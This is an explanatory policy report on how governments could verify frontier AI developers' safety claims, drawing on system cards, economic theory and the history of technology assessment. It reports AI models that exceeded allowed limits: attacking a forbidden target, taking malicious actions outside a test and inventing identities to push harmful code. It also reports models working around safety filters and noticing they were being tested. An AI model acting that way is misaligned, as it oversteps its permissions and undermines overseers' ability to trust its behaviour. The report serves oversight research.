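# Can Governments Check Frontier AI Safety Claims for Themselves?

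## What does it mean for a government to check an AI developer's safety claim?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability available at the time. "General-purpose" means the same model can write software, answer medical questions and help plan experiments. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines the frontier as systems no more than a year behind the best. A small number of companies build such models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Training one takes so much data and computing power that hardly anyone outside those companies could build a comparable model to study.

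Some of these models can do dangerous things. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A company has to decide whether such a model is safe enough to release, and it usually publishes its reasons. These reasons consist of safety claims, which are statements about what the model can do, what it tends to do, what safeguards stop it from doing, or how the company manages risk.

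Governments do not want to rely on AI developers' word, and several have set up bodies to test models themselves. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) grew out of the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park and tests models before release under agreements with their developers, according to the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA). CAISSI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, opened as the US AI Safety Institute and had its present name by late October 2026. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, oversees the duties that the EU's AI Act places on makers of general-purpose models.

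### What developers publish and what they keep

A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model, reporting its own tests and those of invited outsiders. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages. Fable and Mythos are the same model, but Fable is the public version, with extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos is a less restricted version for vetted organisations. The card covers weapons, hacking, harmful requests and the model's honesty, among other topics. Anthropic states in the card that it ran most of the tests in-house.

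A safety framework is a policy that a company writes in advance for all its models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists four things a framework should contain: how the company will identify risks, how it will measure them and how much risk it will accept, what it will do to reduce them, and who decides. The framework centres on an if-then rule. If a model reaches a stated level of danger, the company must have a stated level of protection in place, and if it cannot provide that protection, it should pause.

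Real frameworks are looser. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve of them on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. The wording is a bigger obstacle to checking compliance than the low scores. Most companies qualify their most important steps, including a pause in development, with phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate", and a company that promised only to consider pausing can hardly break its promise. Lawmakers have still begun to rely on these frameworks. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice must supply theirs to the AI Office, and California's SB-53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, though it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

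Even a very long card leaves the developer knowing far more than its readers. Brundage and colleagues point out that public information rarely includes the exact conditions of a test, or enough detail to tell whether the result applies in other settings or whether the company softened or withheld bad news. The developer also has early snapshots of the model, a "helpful-only" version with no safeguards, the training record, and logs of how its own staff use the model, none of which outsiders ever handle. Anthropic reported, for instance, that Mythos 5.1 had worked around safety filters or permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, but readers cannot check that figure because it comes from internal logs.

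Some of this secrecy is reasonable, since a full account of how a model was tested for bioweapons risks would help people who want bioweapons. But *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) found "systemic opacity" in key areas of the industry and recommended that the state "trust but verify".

### Five kinds of safety claim

What a government would have to do to verify a claim depends on what sort of claim it is.

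Capability claims concern the most a model can do. The ones that matter for safety are usually negative, meaning that the model cannot do something. For example, Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.1 cannot yet replace the rare experts needed to develop novel biological or chemical weapons. Negative claims are hard to test because a model may fail only because the tester did not try hard enough to draw out its abilities. That effort, which testers call elicitation, includes better prompts, better tools, more computing and sometimes further training.

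A company making a safeguard claim accepts that the model might be able to do the harmful thing, but says that the model will refuse or a filter will block it. OpenAI described Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals) than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic wrote that it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1. The value of Anthropic's statement depends on how hard people searched for one.

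A tendency claim is about what a model does when it could do otherwise. For example, OpenAI gave its models extremely hard hacking exercises and planted an easier but forbidden target nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs, while Astra did so in none. OpenAI cautions that this result does not establish that Astra would respect every real-world boundary.

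A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them has the model. Security claims are about protecting the weights from thieves, or from the model's own misuse of the company's systems. For example, OpenAI says it encrypts Astra's checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) and has tightened control over who can access them.

Finally, process claims are about the company's conduct, such as the claim that it followed its own framework. OpenAI wrote that its framework required safeguards even for internal use of Astra, and that it had paused noncompliant internal workloads until they complied.

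A decision to release a model normally rests on several of these claims. Anthropic kept the same biological safeguards on Fable 5.1 as on the previous Fable because it judged that the new model had not crossed the next danger threshold. If that capability claim is wrong, the safeguards are protecting against a more dangerous model than they were chosen for.

### Five depths of checking

Checking can range from an official reading a PDF to a team of inspectors in the company's offices. The table lists five levels of checking and what a checker can learn at each.

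| Depth | What the checker needs | Capability, safeguard and tendency claims | Security and process claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the report | The published card and framework | Whether the evidence, if accurate, would support the claim | Whether the company's account fits its own written rules |
| Reanalysing the developer's data | Raw results, transcripts, graders' scores | Whether the reported numbers follow from the data | Little, unless the data include access logs or minutes |
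| Rerunning its tests | The model, the test materials, computing | Whether the result comes out the same again | Security: whether an earlier trial break-in still fails. Process: nothing |
| Running new tests | The model, often without safeguards, and the checker's own experts | Whether the claim survives conditions the developer did not choose | Security: whether a new trial break-in fails. Process: nothing |
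| Inspecting the company | Records, systems, staff interviews | Whether the company left tests out, or tested a different version from the one it released | Whether the protections exist, and who decided what and when |

Careful reading can show that a claim is too vague to be true or false, but it won't reveal that a test was run incorrectly. Nineteen days after releasing Astra, OpenAI revised the model's published scores on a health benchmark because it had misconfigured the original runs. No reader of the first version could have spotted this mistake, which was unrelated to dangerous capabilities, but someone rerunning the benchmark might well have.

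Running a new test can give a different answer from rerunning the developer's test. Anyone who repeated OpenAI's forbidden-target exercise on Astra would probably have got a result close to OpenAI's zero. AISI instead put Astra in simulations of difficult hacking challenges where internet access seemed to be on by accident and earlier attempts had failed. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra took malicious actions outside the exercise, which in some cases included inventing identities to get harmful code accepted into a simulated open-source project. When AISI ruled out internet use more explicitly, the count dropped to 2 in 500. OpenAI published these findings in its own card. They do not contradict the zero, because the two exercises offered different temptations, but they show that a zero on one exercise is weak evidence of how a model will behave in another. AISI's results are also harder to interpret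 because Astra frequently considered that the setting might be simulated, and AISI does not yet know how far this influenced what it did.

Testing a model does little to check claims about security or process. Prompting it can't show whether a company encrypts its checkpoints or paused the workloads it said it had paused. Someone has to inspect the company's systems and records. Developers publish some of this information themselves. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), for example, discusses the security of the company's model weights, but the public version is redacted.

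### Independence in money, data, method and publication

A checker can have deep access to the evidence and still depend on the company it is examining. An independent check is a test of a claim by someone who does not depend on the company making it for money, data, method, or permission to publish. The checker is financially independent if the company neither pays it nor could cut off its income. It is independent on data if it can get the evidence it needs without the company choosing what it sees, and on method if it picks the tests and sets the pass mark. It is free to publish if it can release its findings without anyone's consent.

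Control over the method, access to data and freedom to publish often don't go together. Stelling and colleagues chose their own criteria and published low marks for the whole industry, but they had only the data that companies had made public. They acknowledge that written commitments may not match what companies do.

Apollo Research, a London start-up that looks for deceptive behaviour in models, had more access when it tested Astra before release. It had three days, including two with high-throughput access to a version whose reasoning it could read. Because it could not read GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning, it had to compare Astra with the older GPT-5.5 when measuring how often the models remarked on being tested. The data limited what this check could show. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence in either direction, because the testing window was so short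 and the model was so often aware of the test. OpenAI also published that conclusion.

An auditing firm that a developer hires and gives access to its records would have plenty of data, but it would also have a reason to keep the developer happy. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to disclose their financial ties, and want someone to find ways to pay them that don't go through the developer.

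Taxpayers fund government bodies, which makes them less dependent on developers for money. AISI also designed its own Astra exercise, but it relied on OpenAI to provide a model voluntarily, and CEPA notes that AISI has no power to impose decisions on companies. How freely AISI can publish is harder to judge from outside. It published its evaluation of an earlier Claude Mythos within a week and warned that the model could hack into critical infrastructure. But Brundage and colleagues find that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information. Even a tester that is free to publish may want to stay on good terms with a developer to keep its access.

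### One capability claim at all five depths

Anthropic's framework sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the first, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. Anthropic accepts that Mythos 5.1 crosses this threshold. A model crosses the second, CB-2, if it could functionally replace the rare expert talent that novel weapons require. In September 2026, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2. In November, it reached the same conclusion about the successor, Mythos 5.2.

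One way to check a claim is to read the published results, as the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) does in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, which quotes the November card. Participants used the model on demanding research tasks, one of which involved bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria. No submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. However, graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5, and 13 of the 16 bacteriophage participants thought the task impossible in the allotted 16 hours without it. The low feasibility scores support Anthropic's claim, but the time savings suggest that the margin is shrinking. Mowshowitz agrees with the verdict but complains that nobody outside the company can tell what score would have reversed it. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* also lists an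 updated threshold for novel weapons among its recent changes, which makes comparison with older cards risky.

With the raw data, an official could see how far the graders disagreed, and whether the top score of 3 came from a consensus or from one harsh grader. The teams also reported significant operational problems, which Anthropic attributed partly to its products and tools and not necessarily to the model. The official could reanalyze the data to separate the teams that lost time to these problems from the rest. If the affected teams lowered the overall scores, the model is more capable than those scores suggest.

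A rerun would need new participants, new graders and the Mythos form of the model, because Fable's safeguards would interfere. With only 16 people to a task, it would be worth checking whether a second group got similar results. The September card also lists automated tests relevant to CB-2, such as one on designing RNA sequences, which would be far cheaper to repeat. But a rerun would still use the developer's choice of task, so even a perfect replication wouldn't help if work on bacteriophages is a poor stand-in for work on weapons.

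A government could also design new tests, perhaps using knowledge the company doesn't have, since CEPA says the state institutes can draw on national security information that the labs lack. Their specialists could set a task closer to the real obstacles in weapons work, allow weeks where Anthropic allowed hours, and fix the tools that failed. If feasibility then rose to 7 out of 10, the claim would be in serious doubt. If it stayed at 3, the claim would be stronger, but only up to the level of effort the government's testers had put in.

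Inspectors could ask about what the card leaves out, such as whether Anthropic ran other biology tests, whether its own specialists disagreed with the verdict, and why it revised the threshold in August. They could also ask the people who made the decision, as Mowshowitz does, what result would have made them say yes. If someone wrote that result down before the tests, the government can hold the company to it. Otherwise, "falls short of CB-2" is an expert judgement, and an inspector can establish how carefully the company reached it but has no fixed standard to measure it against.

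## What does research say about when officials can judge technical claims?

An inspector who obtains a company's test records still has to understand them. Scholars of public administration have studied what gives officials the expertise to do this, and economists have studied how far officials could get without that expertise by relying on what interested parties tell them. Most of this research is not about AI, but it supports fairly sharp predictions about which public bodies will be able to check a developer's claims and which will end up taking the developer's word.

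### Analytic capacity

Analytic capacity is a public body's ability to obtain, produce, judge and use technical evidence. The idea owes a lot to the Canadian political scientist Michael Howlett. His *Policy Analytical Capacity as a Source of Policy Failure* (2007) includes the research a government can conduct or access, its skill with statistics, modelling and forecasting, and its ability to explain the results to the people concerned. Howlett also borrowed a list of what such capacity depends on: qualified researchers, good data, ways of working with outside experts, a culture that tolerates risk, and demand for research. Demand is easy to overlook, but even excellent analysts achieve little if ministers never ask them questions.

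*Policy Capacity* (Wu, Ramesh and Howlett, 2015) presents the idea as a grid that crosses three kinds of skill (analytical, operational and political) with three levels at which a government can have them (individual, organisational and system-wide). The examples below show what each of the nine cells might mean for a body that tests AI models.

| Level | Analytical | Operational | Political |
|---|---|---|---|
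| Individual | A tester can design a fair test of bioweapons knowledge | A manager can get the test done in the week available | An official knows who needs the result, and when |
| Organisation | The body has its own methods, data and computing | It can hire specialists and coordinate them | It can work with developers without giving way to them |
| System | Universities train enough people in the field | Laws and budgets supply powers and money | Legislators and the public take its findings seriously |

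The grid is a checklist and has no formula for adding up its cells. *Mapping scientific research on policy capacity*, a review of the field, found that researchers define and measure policy capacity in different ways. Rankings of whole governments therefore deserve some suspicion.

The Canadian evidence is mixed. Howlett judged federal capacity "reasonably high by historical and comparative standards", though uneven between departments, and found the provinces much weaker and inclined to short-term thinking. Most unions, charities, think tanks and parties had little or no capacity. Howlett was more pessimistic in a later article, *Policy analytical capacity and evidence-based policy-making* (2009), citing studies that found low capacity in many governments, even in advanced countries such as Canada.

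Howlett also cites Page and Jenkins (2005), who found that fairly junior British officials had substantial responsibility for policy, seldom worked on the subjects they had trained in, and did not stay long in one job. Such a generalist may be very good at running a consultation, but deciding whether a task about bacteriophages is a fair stand-in for weapons work takes different skills.

### What a company's word is worth

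An official who can't judge a claim could ask the company, which knows the answer better than anyone. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes how much the official would learn. In its model, a sender knows the truth, and a receiver has to act on what the sender says. Sending a message carries no penalty and the receiver cannot check it, so economists call this cheap talk.

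In the standard case, the truth is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. For a regulator, the number might stand for how freely a company ought to deploy a model, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (without restriction). The regulator wants to pick the right number, and its loss is the square of its error. The company wants the regulator to pick a number that is too high by a fixed amount b, called the bias, and its loss is the square of the distance between the regulator's pick and that higher number.

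If the regulator believed whatever number the company gave, the company would exaggerate. The regulator would learn to correct for this, the company would exaggerate more, and precise statements would soon be worthless. Vague statements can still be informative. When the only options are "low", "middle" and "high", the company can exaggerate only by a whole category. If it wants only slightly more freedom than it should have, it may choose the honest category because the next one would go well beyond what it wants.

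The regulator responds to each category by picking its midpoint. A company exactly on a border t wants t + b and must be indifferent between the two neighbouring categories, so t + b must lie halfway between their midpoints. Each category is therefore 4b wider than the one below it, as *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (2026) shows in a recent restatement. Across N categories, this widening takes up 2N(N−1)b of the total length of 1, so N categories can exist only if 2N(N−1)b is below 1.

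With b = 0.05, three categories fit because they require 0.6, but four do not because they would require 1.2. The borders between the three categories are at 0.133 and 0.467. The table gives the best case for several levels of bias. Its last column shows how much the regulator's expected squared error falls compared with hearing nothing.

| Bias b | Most messages possible | Width of each category | Error removed |
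|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 5 | 0.04, 0.12, 0.20, 0.28, 0.36 | 92% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13, 0.33, 0.53 | 81% |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.30, 0.70 | 63% |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.10, 0.90 | 27% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 1.00 | 0% |

A slightly biased company is still well worth listening to. But the categories are widest at the high end, the direction in which the company wants to move the regulator. At b = 0.05, "high" covers more than half of the possible true values, while "low" covers about an eighth. So a company's bad news about its own model is more informative than its reassurance. Once the bias reaches 0.25, which is not an extreme disagreement on a scale from 0 to 1, the regulator can learn nothing from what the company says.

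Nobody has measured b, the gap between the sender's and receiver's preferences, for an AI developer and its regulator, and it probably varies with the claim. A company and its government both want to keep model weights away from thieves, but they are more likely to disagree about delaying a lucrative release. Crawford and Sobel show that the receiver, here the regulator, does better as the two sides' preferences get closer, provided they settle on the most informative way of communicating. They may instead settle into a pattern where the company's messages carry no information and the regulator ignores them, which is always possible in the model.

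The formula also assumes that people lie whenever lying benefits them. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) uses it as a benchmark for the honesty of language models, since an adviser who conveys much finer detail than the formula allows is being more honest than self-interest would dictate. Company employees can also be more honest than the formula assumes, and false statements to a government can bring legal trouble. But a regulator would still need some way to tell whether a company was honest.

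### When a company can prove what it says

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most economic theories of communication into two groups. In the first, known as cheap talk, the sender can lie freely. In the second, the sender can withhold information but cannot lie, because anyone can verify the sender's statements. The second group yields much more optimistic results.

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) uses boxes of apples to explain why sellers disclose what they know. Buyers know that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. If the seller stays silent, buyers should assume the box is empty, since a seller with three apples could have said "at least three". If the seller says "at least six", they should conclude there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said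 seven. Buyers always assume the lowest number that fits the statement, so the seller's best policy is to reveal the exact number. This holds even if the seller is a monopolist. Paul Milgrom reached the same result independently in the same year.

If Grossman's result held for AI, governments would need much less testing capacity. Officials could assume the worst about anything a system card left out, as long as it was consistent with the text, and developers would quickly fill the gaps. But disclosure is often incomplete. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) notes that AI suppliers can highlight favourable benchmarks, say less about limitations and safety risks, and choose what goes into voluntary model cards. Several of Grossman's assumptions do not hold for AI.

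Verification has to be free and public. Anyone can count apples, but few people can repeat a bioweapons evaluation, and publishing its details could be dangerous. The statement also has to be precise enough to be false. Grossman gives the example of a doctor who claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. No one can verify this claim because "best" has no clear meaning. The phrases "may consider" and "as appropriate" in companies' safety frameworks are also too vague to verify.

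Buyers also have to know that the seller has counted. Outsiders often don't know which tests a developer ran, so silence might mean a bad result or no test. Suppose the truth is again a number from 0 to 1, where higher is better, and officials think there is an even chance that the company ran the test. A company that wants to look as good as possible will publish any result above 0.41 and hide the rest, because 0.41 is the score officials will expect if they see no result. Even if officials are 90% sure that the company ran the test, it can hide any result below 0.24. Officials can expose these low results by finding out which tests the company ran.

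A government could order companies to publish every test result, but companies might then choose not to test. When a company has to publish both good and bad results, testing does not, on average, improve how outsiders rate its model. A duty to publish therefore works better alongside a duty to test.

Disclosure can also be expensive, but Grossman's result still holds when the cost is small. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) shows that full disclosure fails only when the cost is so high that some companies would do worse by disclosing than by letting everyone assume the worst. For AI developers, much of the cost may come from what competitors learn. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its unreleased Claude Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. The announcement warned defenders and also gave rivals an idea of how far Anthropic had got.

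Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, builds a model of this dilemma. A lab has verified evidence of a dangerous capability and decides whether to publish a warning, and a rival then decides whether to speed up its own research. Labs with a valuable lead lose most from being chased, so they stay silent more often. Suppose that:

- 60% of dangerous findings come from labs with such a lead;
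- the rival speeds up only if it puts the chance of a lead at 40% or more;
- being chased costs a leading lab 2 units and any other lab 1;
- issuing a warning is worth 1.4 units to the lab, before the cost of preparing it.

In that case, the rival speeds up after half of all warnings. Leading labs with dangerous findings issue warnings less than half as often as other labs, so governments would hear least from the companies whose warnings they need most.

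In Ding's model, rewarding labs for issuing warnings produces more warnings, but it also makes the rival more likely to speed up after each one. Adding a confidential channel can reduce this reaction to public warnings, which is one argument for giving a government body information that the public doesn't get. The model is theoretical, though, and Ding concedes that public records cannot establish whether Anthropic's announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule.

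Grossman also considers products whose quality is too costly to describe or verify. A car buyer can't assess the workmanship, but anyone can see when the car breaks down, so the seller can offer a warranty against breakdowns instead of proof of quality. Warranties are less promising for frontier AI, because no developer could compensate everyone for a pandemic, and investigators might never trace one to a particular model.

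### Why judging research takes research

In Grossman's example, an ulcer patient's doctor could explain all the evidence instead of boasting, but the patient would need about four years of medical school to understand it. Officials reading an AI developer's evidence can be in the same position. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) expected developers to have more information than regulators, and to have it sooner. It also warned that some tacit knowledge would be hard to convey even if the law required companies to share it.

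*Absorptive Capacity* (Cohen and Levinthal, 1990), a study of companies, defines the term as a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, take it in and put it to commercial use. This ability depends mostly on what the firm already knows. The paper cites an experiment in which students who had learned the programming language Pascal picked up a second language, LISP, much more effectively than students who started with LISP, partly because they already understood the concepts. A firm's own research therefore produces new findings and also helps it understand other people's.

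Hiring experts is a slow remedy. Cohen and Levinthal cite evidence that new technical staff take considerable time to become integrated into a firm, and they argue that consultants can't quickly acquire knowledge specific to the firm. One brilliant specialist, such as a lone AI expert in an agency of lawyers, isn't enough either, because colleagues need enough background to understand what the specialist tells them, and in a fast-moving field one person may not spot everything that matters.

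Cohen and Levinthal (1990) describe a problem they call "lockout". A firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field no longer recognises the signs that the field has become important, so it sees no reason to start again, and catching up becomes more expensive the longer it waits. Similarly, a government that waits for clear evidence of danger before hiring testers may lack the expertise to recognise that evidence when it appears.

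A regulator doesn't need everything a competitor needs, however, because it only has to judge a model, not build one. According to Cohen and Levinthal, a firm's own research matters most when outside knowledge is hard to learn and not aimed at the firm's needs, and hardly matters when anyone can absorb that knowledge without training. An official who has never trained a model can still notice that a framework commits a company to nothing. Judging whether testers tried hard enough to draw out a dangerous ability is much harder for someone who has never done such testing.

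### An agency that learns only from the industry

Nolan McCarty's *The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry* (2017) models a regulator with hardly any expertise of its own. In the model, a legislature decides whether to give an agency power over a firm. The firm understands the consequences of different policies, while the agency can learn about them only by watching how the firm regulates itself. As the field becomes more complex, policy moves closer to what the firm wants, even without bribery. Weber's *Structural Reform as Antidote to Complexity Capture* (2012) calls the danger of relying on industry for information "complexity capture".

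McCarty's second, less obvious result is that a firm puts less effort into regulating itself when the agency's aims differ from its own, because the agency might learn from that effort and use what it learns to impose rules the firm dislikes. A strict agency that knows little may therefore have less to learn from than a friendly one. Applied to AI, this would mean that developers run fewer internal safety tests, or write less down, as a tougher regulator gets closer to using the results against them.

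*Regulatory capture and quality* (2017) models an interest group that produces more information when it has some hope of winning the official over. In the model, the best official starts out more opposed to the group than the politicians are but can be persuaded by good work, because the group would have no reason to do good work for an official it couldn't influence. The article illustrates this with two rulemakings at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which can show that the mechanism is plausible but not how common it is.

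How well McCarty's model fits AI depends on whether a government can learn anything without the companies. For some claims, it can. AISI needed OpenAI to supply GPT-6 Astra, but its own hacking exercise brought out misbehaviour that OpenAI's test had not, so AISI could do more than watch OpenAI regulate itself. The model fits security and process claims better, because almost all the evidence about them is inside the company.

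### Why officials bother to become experts

Money for training won't help much if officials have no reason to learn. Gailmard and Patty (2007), in *Slackers and Zealots*, start from the fact that expertise takes effort to acquire and much of it has little value outside government. They argue that officials who care about policy will make the effort if they can use what they learn, so they need discretion over decisions and enough job security to stay until the knowledge is useful. Officials who don't care about policy won't make the effort even under those conditions.

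A simplified calculation shows how the two conditions combine. Suppose that mastering a subject takes an official 2 units of effort, and that seeing the knowledge shape a decision is worth 5 units to them. With a 50% chance of still having the job and a 50% chance of having any say, the expected benefit is 1.25, so the official doesn't bother. If both chances rise to 80%, the benefit is 3.2, which exceeds the effort. If only one rises to 80%, the benefit is 2, which just matches the effort.

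The drawback of this arrangement for politicians is that the officials most willing to learn are those with strong views about policy, and the discretion that motivates them also lets them act on those views. A government that gives AI testers no influence over releases may avoid that risk, but it should expect the keenest testers to look for other work.

An agency's formal discretion means little if politicians overrule it whenever someone objects. *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (Carpenter, 2001) traces how the US Post Office and the Department of Agriculture gained autonomy in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. They built reputations for competence among many groups with little else in common, which made overruling them politically risky. The Interior Department, which had no comparable reputation, did not gain the same freedom. This poses a problem for new agencies,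 which need independence to do the work that would earn them a reputation.

### Staff shortages and turnover

Researchers have tested some of these ideas on real agencies. *Organizational Capacity, Regulatory Review, and the Limits of Political Control* (Bolton, Potter and Thrower, 2016) examined thousands of reviews by the White House office that checks draft US regulations, and found that reviews took longer when the office was short of staff. The study measured time, which is only a rough guide to quality. But a body testing an AI model before release usually can't take longer, because the company has set the release date, so a staff shortage would more likely mean fewer tests and less effort on each.

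The effects of turnover are hard to measure because staff often leave agencies that are already doing badly. *Political Turnover, Bureaucratic Turnover, and the Quality of Public Services* (Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco, 2022) avoids this problem by comparing Brazilian towns where the governing party narrowly lost an election with towns where it narrowly won. A change of party led to more staff replacement in municipal schools, where test scores were 0.05 to 0.08 standard deviations lower. The effect is small, and schools are very different from AI laboratories, but the design makes it fairly credible that the upheaval itself did harm.

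Losing staff to industry is a more familiar worry in technical regulation. Chicago Booth's *How "Revolving Doors" between Banks and Regulators Could Improve Oversight* reports that regulators had found it harder to attract and keep talent over 25 years. The article describes how movement between the two sides could either weaken or improve oversight. An official who hopes to be hired by a bank might go easy on it, or might learn the rules thoroughly because banks pay for that knowledge. The researchers used enforcement activity to study the question, called their evidence "admittedly naïve to some extent", and left open whether the revolving door makes regulation less effective.

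When someone leaves a testing body, the effect probably depends on what they take with them. Howlett observes that governments and other organisations often have consultants do their analysis, which makes much of the work short-lived. If the organisation keeps the methods, code and reasons for past judgements, a successor can build on them. Otherwise the organisation has to relearn them, with the delays that Cohen and Levinthal describe.

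### Conditions to test

These theories could turn out to be wrong about AI, so it helps to turn them into conditions that someone could check at a real public body:

1. Staff do research of the kind they judge. Given a model and a published result, they can reproduce the result without the developer's help, or explain why they can't.
2. The body knows which tests a company ran, including those missing from the system card. Otherwise it can't tell a bad result from a test that never happened.
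3. It can produce some evidence of its own, and companies keep supplying the rest after an unfavourable finding. If cooperation shrinks each time the body is strict, McCarty's model fits.
4. Its findings can change a decision. There should be cases where a release, a safeguard or a rule would have been different without them.
5. Specialists stay well beyond the time it takes to train them, and their methods remain usable when they leave.
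6. Several groups with different interests would object if a minister or a company tried to silence it.
7. It keeps a record of how companies' unsupported statements turn out, sorted by type of claim. Cheap-talk theory predicts that these statements will be least informative where the company's interests differ most from the public's.

A body could meet some of these conditions for one type of claim and fail them for another. The conditions could also prove unnecessary. If generalist officials with no research experience regularly caught errors that developers had missed, Cohen and Levinthal's argument would apply much less to regulators than to firms.

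## What have government evidence offices and evaluation units achieved?

Legislators had trouble judging technical claims long before frontier AI. In 1963 Senator Edward Bartlett complained that US congressional committees often got their advice on a scientific programme from "the very scientists who have conceived the program" and who would spend its budget, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020). Congress eventually responded by creating its own advisory body, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which operated from 1974 to 1995. OTA could gather evidence and advise Congress, but it could not stop a programme or make anyone act on its findings. The same is true of most budget offices, auditors and evaluation units, so their history shows how much expert advice can achieve without the power to block anything.

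### How the Office of Technology Assessment worked

A board of six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, governed the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). The board appointed the director and could subpoena witnesses and documents. Executive agencies had to give OTA information when it asked. However, the law barred OTA from running laboratories or test facilities, so it could examine other people's evidence but couldn't do its own experiments.

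OTA's budget rose from $2 million in its first year to $21.3 million in its last full year. Congress capped OTA's staff (at 143 from 1985 onwards), and the office relied heavily on contractors. It produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents.

*Reassessing the Office of Technology Assessment* (Warner, 1984), a critical paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, describes how OTA produced a full report. A small team wrote it, with contractors doing large portions of the work. An advisory panel of 12 to 20 people from science, industry, labour and consumer groups usually met three times to criticise the draft. Up to 100 outsiders might also review it, though the team decided which criticisms to accept. The director and then the board had to approve the final text. Each report took one to two years and cost $500,000 on average.

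Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House science committee, said in 2001 that the reports too often arrived well after Congress had decided. An office working at that pace today would finish its report on a frontier model after the developer had replaced the model, perhaps several times.

Reports from the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) gave Congress options without recommending one, partly to protect the office. Cato Unbound's *The Political Economy of Expertise* (2019) recounts that Congress disliked the direction OTA took under its second director, who lasted less than a year, and that his successor, John Gibbons, worked to keep it out of controversy. By 1991, a joint project of two Washington think tanks, one conservative and one centrist, found that both parties considered OTA highly credible, largely because it avoided "taking firm stands on policy issues".

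In *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996), the political scientist Bruce Bimber attributes this neutrality to OTA having many clients. A president's adviser serves one person and can share that person's politics, but OTA served dozens of committees with rival aims and would have lost some of them as clients if it had taken sides.

### A test of the case for "Star Wars"

OTA was neutral on policy, but it still contradicted the government on a technical question. In March 1983 President Reagan announced a research programme whose ultimate goal was to eliminate the threat from nuclear missiles. The programme became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or "Star Wars", and many of its proposed weapons would fire lasers or particle beams from space. OTA commissioned Ashton Carter, an MIT researcher who later became US defence secretary, to assess whether such a defence was plausible.

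Carter (1984), in *Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space*, used his full access to classified studies, but he had no system to test because the proposed defences were "only paper concepts". He therefore looked for weaknesses that any version of the system would share.

Timing was one of them. A missile is most vulnerable in its boost phase, while its engines are burning and before it has released its warheads and decoys. This phase lasted about three minutes for the American MX missile and five for the Soviet SS-18. But studies for the Pentagon itself had found that a missile the size of the MX could finish burning in under a minute if it carried 25% less payload. It would also finish at an altitude of only 80 to 90 kilometres, where the atmosphere would shield it from some of the beams. The Soviet Union could take away most of the defenders' time to shoot by accepting a lighter payload.

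Carter assessed the other proposals in the same way and found that each had a known countermeasure. The Soviet Union could generally build these countermeasures with existing technology at fairly low cost, while nobody could yet build the defence or say what it would cost. The defence also had to stop every kind of attack, since the attacker needed only one way through. Carter concluded that a perfect or near-perfect defence was too unlikely for the public to expect or the government to plan around.

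He gave no such verdict on a weaker defence, which might still protect some missile silos. The administration hadn't said what level of protection it wanted, so he had no technical standard for judging the programme. Anyone checking AI developers' vaguer commitments faces the same problem.

The Pentagon asked OTA to withdraw the paper, citing "numerous errors" and "false conclusions". Gibbons asked three outsiders to review both the paper and the Pentagon's criticisms: the physicist Charles Townes, the retired air force general Glenn Kent, and William Perry, a former undersecretary of defence. All three advised him not to withdraw it. Warner objects that none of them was sympathetic to SDI. Carter also thanks Kent in the paper, which makes the review less independent than it might seem. One of the groups that attacked Carter's technical work had its own interest in the outcome, because it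 belonged to the SDI office. Warner names the critics but does not explain what errors they found.

Warner's complaints about procedure are stronger. OTA issued the study as a background paper, which did not need the board's approval. It cost $29,700, $300 less than the director could spend without asking the board. Board members received it on a Monday, and a senator released it the next day. An army official had warned that the draft contained sensitive material, but nobody formally cleared it for publication. Commentators then cited it as OTA's official view. Bypassing the board allowed OTA to publish a technical verdict without political approval, but it also let opponents attack the process without addressing the physics.

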